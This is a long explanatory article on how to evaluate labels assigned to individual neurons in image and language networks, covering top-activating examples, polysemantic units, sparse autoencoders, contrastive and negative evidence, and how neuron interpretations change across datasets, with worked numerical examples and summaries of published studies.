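# How to judge claims about what individual neurons in a neural network detect

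## What does it mean to say that a neuron detects something?

An artificial neural network is a program that uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or some text, into an output, such as the name of an object or a guess at the next word. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that govern this arithmetic, so the people who build a network can run it without knowing how it produces its outputs. Interpretability researchers try to find out how. One of their oldest methods is to take the network's components, called neurons, one at a time and say what each detects, such as dogs, song titles, or dates.

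### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron (many papers say "unit") takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes its numbers from the pixels or words, and later layers take theirs from the layers before them.

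In image networks, the same neuron usually recurs at every position in the picture. The set of copies is called a channel, and researchers often treat the channel as the unit and average its activations over positions. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention blocks, where information moves between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In a language model, "neuron" generally means a component of an MLP block, so each neuron has a separate activation at each token. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 of these neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

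Activations can also be negative, at least before the nonlinear function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron in a small story-writing model whose highest values, around +3.5 to +3.9, fall on verbs such as "announced" and "whispered". Its lowest values, around −7, fall mostly on "is" and "are". Anyone who looked only at the highest values would call it a speech-verb detector and miss the strongly negative values on "is" and "are".

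### How researchers arrive at a label

To work out what a neuron detects, a researcher usually runs a dataset through the network, records the neuron's activation on every input, and writes a short description of what the ten or twenty inputs with the highest activations have in common. The dataset is called the probing dataset, those inputs are the top-activating examples, and the description is the label, which papers also call an explanation.

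In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took unusual care in identifying what individual units detect. They compared two image networks of identical design, one trained to classify objects and the other to classify scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. They ran about 200,000 images through both networks and selected the ones that activated each unit most. To find which part of an image mattered, they covered it with a small patch at about 5,000 different positions and recorded how much the activation changed each time. Paid workers then viewed the relevant regions of a unit's top 60 images, named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit. The images included three decoys with strongly negative scores, and workers who failed to reject them could not submit the task.

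For each unit, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated it most, the top 0.03% of 200,000, and reported the share that fitted the label. They call this share precision, but papers differ on the name. If we treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will activate strongly, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label is its recall, and the share of inputs fitting the label that strongly activate the neuron is its precision. In these terms, around 60% of the units in each layer had a recall above 75% among their top 60 images. For the remaining 40% or so, even the best theme a worker could find left out a quarter or more of the images.

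### From 2009 to automated labelling

As early as 2009, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues identified three difficulties with the sorted list in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*: deciding how many inputs to keep, working out what they have in common, and telling which part of each input caused the activation. They proposed synthesising an input instead, starting from random pixels and changing them step by step to raise the activation. This is the origin of feature visualisation. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. Erhan and colleagues also tested each unit's pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

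The evidence for the best-known single neuron in a language model is of a different kind. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon reviews. When they fitted a simple classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews, one unit stood out. Its activations on film reviews formed two separate humps, one for each kind, and a cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. This evidence is considerably stronger than a list of top reviews because it covers the whole range of activations, but it doesn't show what the unit does on text other than reviews.

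*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, applied image synthesis to GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, and produced images clear enough for a lay reader to recognise fur, eyes and wheels. It also included evidence against giving neurons simple labels. One unit's image suggested cats and foxes, but when the method was made to produce images that differed from one another, they showed car bodies as well. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a later example from Dreyer and colleagues (2024), a neuron near the end of the image classifier ResNet50 that has high activations on both lipstick and wild boars.

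By 2023, language models could write the labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2, and then score its own descriptions. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

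By then, polysemantic neurons had led many researchers to look for other units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of components, only a few of which may be active at once. Each component, called an SAE feature, corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the narrow version of Google's published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which have 425,984 features in total. Researchers commonly label these features as they do neurons, from top-activating examples, so most of the difficulties with that evidence apply here too.

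### Four claims in one label

Suppose that an image classifier contains a neuron whose top twenty photographs all show dogs, and a researcher writes "dogs" beside it. A reader may take that label to mean any of the following:

- The neuron's top-activating examples share a property: they show dogs.
- The neuron responds to dogs and to nothing else.
- The network uses the neuron to recognise dogs.
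- The neuron is a better unit of analysis than an arbitrary direction in its layer.

Looking at the twenty photographs is nearly enough to tell whether the top examples share a property. It helps if the viewer doesn't know what answer to expect and counts the misfits. But the photographs can't show which shared property the neuron responds to, because pictures of dogs are also pictures of fur and, very likely, of eyes. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose synthesised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes visible. A more varied set of images included some without eyes, which suggested that the unit was responding to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

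To show that the neuron responds to dogs and nothing else, a researcher must check for two kinds of failure: dogs that leave the neuron inactive, and strong activations on things that are not dogs. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues read a label as a claim about "all and only" the inputs that fit it. For example, a test set might contain 100,000 photographs, 5,000 of which show dogs. If the neuron activates strongly on 2,000 photographs and 1,000 of those show dogs, the label's recall is 50% (the share of strong activations that are on dogs) and its precision is 20% (the share of dog photographs that strongly activate the neuron). The twenty photographs with the highest activations may still all show dogs. Both percentages depend on the threshold for a strong activation, so the claim should state that threshold.

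Testing whether a neuron responds to a concept and "nothing else" also requires choosing which other concepts to test. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) separates the strength of a neuron's association with a concept from its selectivity, defined as that concept's share of the neuron's associations with all the concepts on the list. A short list inflates selectivity. A neuron that responds to dogs will look highly selective if the other concepts are cars and chairs, but perhaps much less so if the list also includes wolves. Knauer and colleagues applied both measures to a network for tabular data, with hospital emergency records as inputs and diagnoses as concepts. They then shuffled the diagnoses among the records to see what scores would arise by chance. Fewer than 1% of the neurons beat chance on both measures.

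None of this shows that the network *uses* the neuron. A dog neuron might track dogs perfectly while the later layers rely on other neurons that carry the same information. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene, most simply by ablation: fix the neuron's activation at zero, or at its average, and see what happens to the output. If the neuron serves to recognise dogs, the network should get worse at dogs and stay about as good at trucks. (Radford and colleagues did something similar when they held the sentiment unit at a positive or a negative value and the network's own reviews mostly turned out favourable or unfavourable to match.)

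Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an ablation can show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what the component does. If ablating the dog neuron lowers overall accuracy, the neuron could have been raising the score for "dog" or lowering the score for "cat". In a similar example from OpenAI, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Researchers can tell such accounts apart by deriving a different prediction from each and testing those predictions. An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the component is irrelevant, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the missing one.

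The claim about the unit of analysis is a comparison between neurons and other directions in the layer, so evidence about the dog neuron alone cannot establish it. A direction in a layer is a weighted sum of the activations of all its neurons, *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Random weights give a random direction, and one can sort the photographs by it exactly as before. If the top photographs for random directions look just as coherent as those for the dog neuron, their coherence for the dog neuron is no reason to single out neurons. Testing the claim therefore requires counting how often people find a clear theme for neurons and how often they find one for random directions under the same procedure.

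Early studies disagreed about whether neurons are more interpretable than random directions. *Feature Visualization* cites Szegedy and colleagues, who found random directions about as meaningful as neurons, and Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who found neurons interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues' own experience fell in between, with random directions often seeming interpretable, but less often than neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* points out that one can describe the same activations in any number of coordinate systems, and the neurons are only one of them. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which creates pressure during training for meaningful properties to line up with neurons. Specialists call such a coordinate system a privileged basis. The pressure is only partial, and polysemantic neurons exist despite it.

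These four claims are not ordered so that each implies the one before it. For example, the unit for cats, foxes and cars responds to more than one thing, but the network may well depend on it to recognise all three.

### Why researchers still study single neurons

SAE features have not displaced neurons, partly because they have drawbacks too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that SAEs need extra training, rebuild activations imperfectly and can have polysemantic features. They looked for the smallest set of components that reproduces how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. About 200 neurons reproduced this behaviour almost perfectly, which made neurons comparable to SAE features. They argue that earlier comparisons favoured SAEs in part because researchers had measured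 the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. Some learned features may also not be very different from neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate an MLP block's computation, and finds many features that closely follow the activation of one neuron. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same Llama model for small groups of neurons that work together. In one group, six neurons in six layers made words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing all six disrupted most predictions, but removing any one did almost no damage. Such groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the test prompts. So this recent work mostly supports using small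 sets of neurons, and it supports labelling a single neuron less than one might expect.

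## What do top-activating examples leave out?

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000,000 tokens of text through a language model and records one neuron's activation on each. The neuron responds to two subjects, A and B, and its activation is zero on everything else. For each subject, the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 8 on the 2,000 tokens about A and 5 on the 8,000 tokens about B.

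The researcher then reads the top 20 examples. Twenty is 1% of the 2,000 tokens about A, and about 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so the twentieth-highest activation on A will be near 10.3. An activation on B would have to be 5.3 standard deviations above B's mean to get that high, which happens roughly once in 20 million draws. With only 8,000 tokens about B, the chance that any of them reaches the top 20 is below one in a thousand. The researcher therefore labels the neuron "A", even though B accounts for 80% of the responses and about 71% of the total activation (8,000 × 5 = 40,000, against 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 for A).

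Reading further down the list doesn't help much. The top 100 would almost certainly still be all A, and the top 1,000 would include only about ten tokens on B. Sampling tokens at random is no better, because 99% of them have an activation of zero, so a random 20 would usually include none that activate the neuron.

### Weaker responses with a different meaning

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a channel in the image classifier ResNet-50 whose highest activations are for images of snow and skiing, and whose lower activations are largely for images of dogs. Earlier labelling methods, which used only the top images, identified the snow but missed the dogs. A second channel in the same layer responded mostly to birds, with different kinds of bird at different activation levels, so "birds" would have been an adequate label.

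To find out how common such neurons are, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) labelled several ranges of each neuron's activations separately in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They worked mainly with the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller image network, and a dataset in which people had outlined and named the objects in each picture. A clustering algorithm divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, a program searched for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best matched the parts of the images where the activation fell in that range. They scored each match by dividing the area that the concepts and the activations shared by the area that either covered.

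One unit's labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks, depending on the activation range. Another responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as the activation rose, so a label based only on the top range would have been too narrow. La Rosa and colleagues went through 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the five ranges. Mu and Andreas (2020), who considered only the highest activations, reported 31%. The gap probably overstates how much the top examples leave out, because five labels offer more chances of an unrelated pair than one. La Rosa and colleagues also call the judgement subjective.

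They also checked the weakest activations. In untrained networks, whose units have learned nothing, the same search returned vague labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". In the trained ResNet18, it returned labels of this kind for 93% of the lowest activation ranges, 37% of the second-lowest, 1% of the middle ranges and none of the top two. So these units' weakest responses are mostly meaningless, but their middle-range responses usually aren't.

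In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found something close to the arrangement of A and B in a language model. They gave Llama-3.2-3B news stories from four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology) and examined components of its hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, rather than MLP neurons. For the components most strongly associated with a category, the activations on each category formed a rough bell curve, and the curves for different categories overlapped only a little. The curves overlapped much more for components with weaker associations.

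Haider and colleagues then chose 30% of the components in one late layer and set them to zero, either on every input or only when a component's value lay within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target category. Accuracy on the target category fell by about 93 percentage points in both cases. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points when they zeroed the components on every input and by 48 points when they zeroed only the range. Some of that difference is expected, because zeroing a range changes fewer activations. The 48-point loss also suggests that the ranges are far from separating the four categories cleanly.

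### Inputs that fit the label but do not activate the neuron

A list of the highest activations leaves out the inputs at the other end of the ranking. Suppose the million tokens had included another 38,000 about A that left the neuron at zero. The top 20 would be the same, but the label's precision, the share of tokens about A that activate the neuron, would fall to 5%.

La Rosa and colleagues measured how often activations in the top range overlapped the concept that range was labelled with. Among images that contained the labelled concept, 53% had a top-range activation somewhere on it. The other 47% may still have had weaker activations there. Among images with a top-range activation, only 21% had one that overlapped the labelled concept.

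Researchers can also test a label by making new inputs that fit it. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, used an image generator to make pictures of each label, then expressed the unit's mean activation on them as a percentage of its highest activation on real photographs. For ResNet-50 channels, the labels from one method that relies on top images averaged 28%. A figure well below 100% is expected, because the comparison is with the one photograph in the dataset that activates the unit most. Some individual results are clearer evidence that a label is wrong. One channel in the related network ResNet101 seems to respond to green sports courts, but one method labelled it "miniature schnauzer", and generated pictures of miniature schnauzers produced an activation that rounded to 0%.

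### Properties that the top examples happen to share

A label can fit every top example and still name the wrong shared property. Bouanani and colleagues describe an SAE feature whose top images nearly all contained spiders. Several methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but generated pictures of spiders activated it only weakly. The better label was "spider web". The image with the fifth-highest activation showed a web with no spider, which a person skimming the list could easily overlook.

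More top images of spiders on webs would not settle the matter. What would help is a picture of a spider without a web, and particularly one that fails to activate the feature. Bouanani and colleagues call such inputs contrastive examples and find them as follows:

1. Collect the images with the highest activations. They used 30 for each unit in their main experiment.
2. For each of these, search the dataset for the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average. They measured similarity with CLIP, a network that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared.
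3. Put the two sets side by side and ask what appears in the first but not in the second.

In the spider case, the second set contained spiders and insects but no webs. This gave the person or program choosing a label a reason to prefer "spider web" that the top images alone did not provide.

Bouanani and colleagues first put the question in step 3 to models that accept both images and text, asking for three labels for each of 200 SAE features. The models gave an average of 529 different labels out of 600 when shown the contrastive images, compared with 390 when shown only the top images. Varied labels can still be wrong, but the labels given with contrastive images also predicted activations better for all but one of the models tested.

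Bouanani and colleagues then automated the choice of label. Their program takes CLIP's description of each top image, subtracts what it shares with the description of its contrastive partner, and picks the label closest to what is left. Averaged over four groups of units and three lists of candidate labels, this raised the activation on generated pictures to about 43% of the maximum, from about 38% with a similar method that uses only top images. The correlation between the labels and the activations on real images hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.24 with the basic list of labels. So the contrastive images mostly helped to find labels that activate a unit strongly, and did little to find labels that fit the rest of its range. They also chose the 200 units with the highest average activation in each group, so it is unclear how well the method works on units that are rarely active.

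The quality of the labels depends heavily on the choice of contrastive images. For a feature that responded to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. The subtraction removed what elephants have in common with other animals, and the program chose "elephant tree", a plant. Subtracting half as much gave "African elephant". The problem was larger for photographs of skin lesions, because the top images and their contrastive images were nearly identical by CLIP's measure (an average similarity of 0.96). On these photographs, full subtraction with the basic list of labels gave the worst labels of the five methods compared.

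### Neurons driven by the absence of something

Contrastive examples still start from the top-activating inputs, which are a poor place to look if the neuron responds to something being missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation.

Top-activating examples don't show what suppresses a neuron. For example, if one neuron detects dog fur and another detects the snout of a particular breed, a neuron in the next layer with a weight of +1 on the first and −1 on the second will activate most on furry dogs without that snout. Its top images will all show dogs, but because they also lack lorries, pianos and many other objects, a viewer can't tell from them which missing object matters.

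Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative connection to one that responded to green. The image patches that activated this output most showed only the other colours, while those that activated it least showed green.

This suggests looking at the lowest-ranked examples as well as the highest. The activations have to be measured before the nonlinear function, because a function that turns negative values into zero makes inputs that suppress the neuron look the same as inputs that don't affect it. After such a function, the neuron from a story-writing model whose lowest values fell on "is" and "are" would have looked inactive on those words.

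A low activation on a patch does not by itself show that the patch suppresses the channel, so Hesse and colleagues pasted patches into other images. For each channel in the last main layer of three image classifiers, they took the 100 images with the highest activations and inserted a small patch in a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
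|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches in a corner had only a small effect, whereas the least activating patches removed most of the activation in VGG19 and ResNet-50. The drop was smaller in ViT-B/16, a transformer. This is good evidence that many channels have inputs that suppress them, but it doesn't show that those inputs always form a concept a person could name. In the patches they examined, Hesse and colleagues often found parts of closely related classes. For example, one channel that mattered for recognising Border collies had its lowest activations on Leonbergers, another dog breed.

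They also tested labels containing "NOT" that Mu and Andreas's method had produced. Pasting the negated concept into an image lowered the neuron's activation no more than pasting in a random patch did. A label such as "water AND NOT blue" may therefore reflect only that the neuron's activations seldom overlap with blue areas, even if blue has no effect on the neuron.

Overlooking how a network responds to a missing feature can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which all the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch beside them. An existing correction discouraged the classifier from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The classifier still treated the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy, and it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when they were shown with a patch. Correcting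 for both the presence and the absence of the patch raised this to 43%.

### Looking at the rest of the range

The simplest remedy for the researcher with the neuron for A and B is to divide the activations into ranges and draw a few tokens from each. The expected numbers are:

| Activation | Tokens on A | Tokens on B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 45 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 955 | 11 |
| 6 to 8 | 955 | 1,259 |
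| 4 to 6 | 45 | 5,461 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 | 1,259 |

Taking four tokens from each range gives the researcher 20 to read, as many as before, and about ten of them will concern B. That is enough to reject the label "A". To estimate how often the neuron responds to B, the researcher needs to weight each range by its size, because the four tokens from the top range represent 45 responses and the four from the range between 4 and 6 represent about 5,500. The weighted estimate for B is 80% on average.

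Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a version of this for transcoder features. They divide a feature's activations into 20 bins and draw 100 examples, weighting each by 1/*n*^0.9, where *n* is the number of activations in its bin. The sample therefore includes far more of the rare, strong activations than a random draw would, but still includes weaker ones.

Sampling by activation alone can miss inputs that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare a label with a neuron's activations on every image in a dataset. They estimated that having three people check every image would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample is cheaper, but it will often contain no example of a rare concept. So they used an image-and-text model to estimate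 which images fit the label, and drew images more often when the activation and the estimate, each measured relative to its average, had a large product. To correct for the uneven sampling, they divided each image's contribution by how over-represented it was.

Oikarinen and colleagues' sampling method needed about 30 times fewer human judgements than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. It worked in simulations and in a trial with paid workers, although the trial covered only five neurons, chosen because they had clear concepts. They found that even without a model to guess at the label, sampling images according to activation alone was much better than sampling them at random.

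Another approach is to show the activations that the label does not account for. With A and B, the researcher can set aside every token that fits "A" and sort the rest again, and the new top 20 will all concern B. Oikarinen and Weng's labelling program similarly describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, adding concepts, up to ten, until another one no longer improves the prediction much. They also draw a chart that divides the activations into eight equal ranges from zero to the maximum and shows which classes make up each range. The chart reveals the dogs at lower activations than the snow. The upper ranges contain far fewer images than the lower ones, so the chart needs to include the number of images in each range.

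Even these fuller descriptions leave a lot out. For ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng's labels had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations on new images. That is twice the correlation of the best earlier method, but it accounts for only about 14% of the variation. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, repeated the five-range procedure on 512 units of a scene classifier. When people had outlined the concepts, the labels covered 35% of the activated area in the lowest range and only 18% in the highest. When a model drew the outlines, coverage in the highest range rose to 21%. Even a label fitted to the strongest activations can therefore miss most of the activated area. The higher coverage in the lowest range doesn't mean that weak activations are easier to understand, because the broad labels typical of weak activations cover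 a large area almost automatically.

### Do the strongest activations matter most?

It can still be reasonable to concentrate on the top examples, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation of 10 contributes twice as much to its sums as an activation of 5. Weak activations may also be noise, as the comparison with untrained networks suggests. Golimblevskaia and colleagues call a focus on top examples "especially sensible" for MLP neurons for this reason, and sample the full range only for features that should have one meaning. A milder approach is to include weak activations but count them for less. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) do this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they weight examples by activation when assessing SAE features.

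Oikarinen and Weng tested the argument by setting each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time. They measured how this changed accuracy and loss (a measure of error) on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the sizes of the changes and calculated what share of the total came from the images with the highest activations.

| Images, by activation | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
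| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image among the top 15 mattered nearly nine times as much as an average one, so the argument is right about individual inputs. But 15 images are few, and more than two-thirds of the effect came from outside the top 10%. The effect was more concentrated in the network's last block of layers, where the top 10% accounted for 39% of it.

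Similarly, the A and B neuron's top 20 tokens hold about 0.4% of its total activation. B accounts for 71% of that total, so weighting tokens by activation doesn't justify the label "A". The neuron's effect on later layers might grow faster than its activation, but B would still account for 62% of the effect if it grew with the square of the activation, and 51% if it grew with the cube. A would account for a clear majority, 59%, only if the effect grew with about the fourth power.

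A threshold would justify the label better. If the later layers ignored every activation below 7, about 1,680 tokens on A and 180 on B would remain, and "A" would describe 90% of the activations that had any effect. The label would then be good for activations above 7, but a researcher who had read only the top 20 examples could not know that the threshold existed.

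## Does the interpretation survive a change of dataset?

Reading the whole range of a neuron's activations on one dataset shows only how the neuron responds to the inputs in that dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found how much this matters when they tried to confirm some promising labels on a second text dataset in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

The language model BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number in the final layer's embedding as a neuron. They first looked at questions from the website Quora. The questions that activated neuron 221 most included ones about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. But on passages from Wikipedia, the top examples were sentences that began with a date and described an event, such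 as a pilot ramming a bomber in September 1940. On sentences from novels, the top examples described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

These lists don't refute the label "song titles" by themselves, because if a corpus contains few questions about songs, other text has to fill the top of the ranking. How strongly the dated events activate the neuron matters more than their rank. If they activate it as strongly as songs do, the label covers only part of what the neuron responds to, but if they activate it much less, the label may still be roughly right.

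For each of the 768 neurons, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the ten highest activations in one corpus with the range in another. In 62% of cases the ranges did not overlap, so all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any from the other. Merging the corpora would therefore often hide the disagreement, because the merged top ten would come entirely from one of them.

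### What the annotators found

The full experiment used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other sentences from Wikipedia and 198,085 from novels. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences and recorded any property that several of the sentences shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained either the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or a random draw from the corpus. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or a random draw.

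| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.8 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.9 |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.1 |

The annotators rarely found patterns in randomly drawn examples, so they did not imagine most of the patterns they found in the top examples. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so the patterns are no reason to single out BERT's neurons.

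The table also shows why it helps to have two annotators. Counted separately, their judgements of random draws reported a pattern in 19 of 58 cases, or about a third. A researcher working alone could easily read ten sentences and find a theme where there is none.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then counted the different patterns for each neuron across the four corpora, treating patterns with the same meaning as one. The average was 2.5, whereas a neuron with a single stable meaning should have one. But a single set of sentences can contain several patterns, so the average may overstate how much patterns change between corpora. It is also unclear how neurons were compared, because the four corpora supplied only 5, 8, 6 and 6 of the 25 sets for neurons. If each set came from a different neuron, no neuron could have been compared across corpora. Either the sets came from fewer than 25 neurons or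 the average includes other annotations, and Bolukbasi and colleagues don't explain which.

### Why almost any direction seems to have a meaning

Each sentence's embedding is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of this space. A simple classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from using only its embedding. The sentences that most activate a neuron therefore lie in a different region for each corpus, and those from one corpus may have nothing in common with those from another.

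That explains why the patterns change. To explain why they appear at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that sentences close together in the space tend to be similar. Some cluster of sentences lies furthest along any direction, and those sentences are likely to share a subject or style. This would also account for the patterns found along random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring whether a direction's top ten sentences were as close to each other as they were to their nearest neighbours. The score runs from 0, for no overlap between the two sets of distances, to 1. It averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0004). Within single corpora, the difference was clear only for Quora and the novels. They conclude that the patterns come "primarily" from this local similarity.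 The test can't support that conclusion, because the scores are low even for directions with a pattern, and sentences can also be close together because they share a concept that does have a consistent direction.

A few unusual sentences caused much of the problem in the Quora corpus. One question about a lyric on a Dr. Dre record was among the top ten for 56 different neurons. The 1% of questions that lay furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and the top examples for several neurons were full of nested quotation marks. This further weakens the case for "song titles", because other neurons could have produced a similar list of questions with quoted titles. But unusual sentences cannot be the whole explanation, because the problem persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of questions.

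They also blame the annotators. The six annotators differed widely in how many patterns they reported, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

### Concepts that hold in every corpus

The annotations leave open whether any direction in BERT has the same meaning everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works throughout the space. If mathematics were a global concept, moving in its direction would lead to more mathematical sentences from any starting point, whether among Quora questions or novels.
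- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the direction has that meaning only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A **local concept** has no direction. Its sentences form a cluster, but there is no direction in which they become steadily more common.

Ten top examples can't distinguish between these, because all three can put similar sentences at the top of one corpus's ranking. So Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at whole corpora, using individual tokens as a stand-in for concepts. They took 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in each corpus and did the following for every neuron and token:

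1. Sort the sentences in one corpus by the neuron's activation and divide them into five equal groups.
2. Count how often the token occurs in each group.
3. Call the pair monotonic if the count rises at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or falls at every step.

The first column of figures below gives their results. The other two are calculations of what one would expect by chance, under different assumptions.

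| Monotonic in | Observed share of pairs | Expected if trends in different corpora were unrelated | Expected if there were no trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corpus | 22.7–29.6% | – | 1.7% |
| Two corpora | 7.4–10.9% | 6.1–8.2% | 0.03% |
| Three corpora | 3.0–4.2% | 1.7–2.2% | 0.0005% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.000008% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues give only one chance rate, 1.7%, and it applies to a single corpus. Five different counts can come in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and two of these are monotonic. The probability that a pair is monotonic in all four corpora by luck is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million, so the 1.9% for all four corpora is far above chance even though it is close to 1.7%.

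For a more demanding comparison, we can accept the trends within each corpus but assume they are unrelated across corpora. Multiplying the rates for the four corpora (27.0%, 22.7%, 29.6% and 27.8%) then gives 0.5%, about a quarter of the 1.9% that Bolukbasi and colleagues observed. This comparison could still mislead, because some tokens may be more prone to steady trends than others. The direction of the trends is better evidence. About 1.6% of pairs rose in all four corpora or fell in all four, which is most of the 1.9%. If the directions were unrelated, we would expect only an eighth of the 1.9% to agree.

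BERT has some global directions, but only about 7% of the trends in a typical corpus extend to all four corpora. The tokens with these shared trends on the most neurons were the quotation mark, "can" and "is", which have more to do with grammar than with subjects such as song titles. Trends carried over best between the two Wikipedia corpora, where 10.9% of pairs were monotonic in both and nearly all of these agreed in direction. Checking a label on two samples of similar text is therefore a fairly easy test.

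### From BERT to other language models

The annotation results come from at most 25 neurons in the final layer of one old model. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at layers 2 and 7 only informally, though they believe the same thing happens there.

The numbers examined in the BERT study also differ from what most researchers now mean by a neuron in a language model. They came from a vector that represents a whole sentence, which BERT computes at a marker placed before the first word. The top examples for an MLP neuron instead identify a particular word in each text. The sentence vector also lacks the nonlinear function that makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with single MLP neurons. This makes it less surprising that random directions did as well as neurons in the study, and the same may not be true for MLP neurons.

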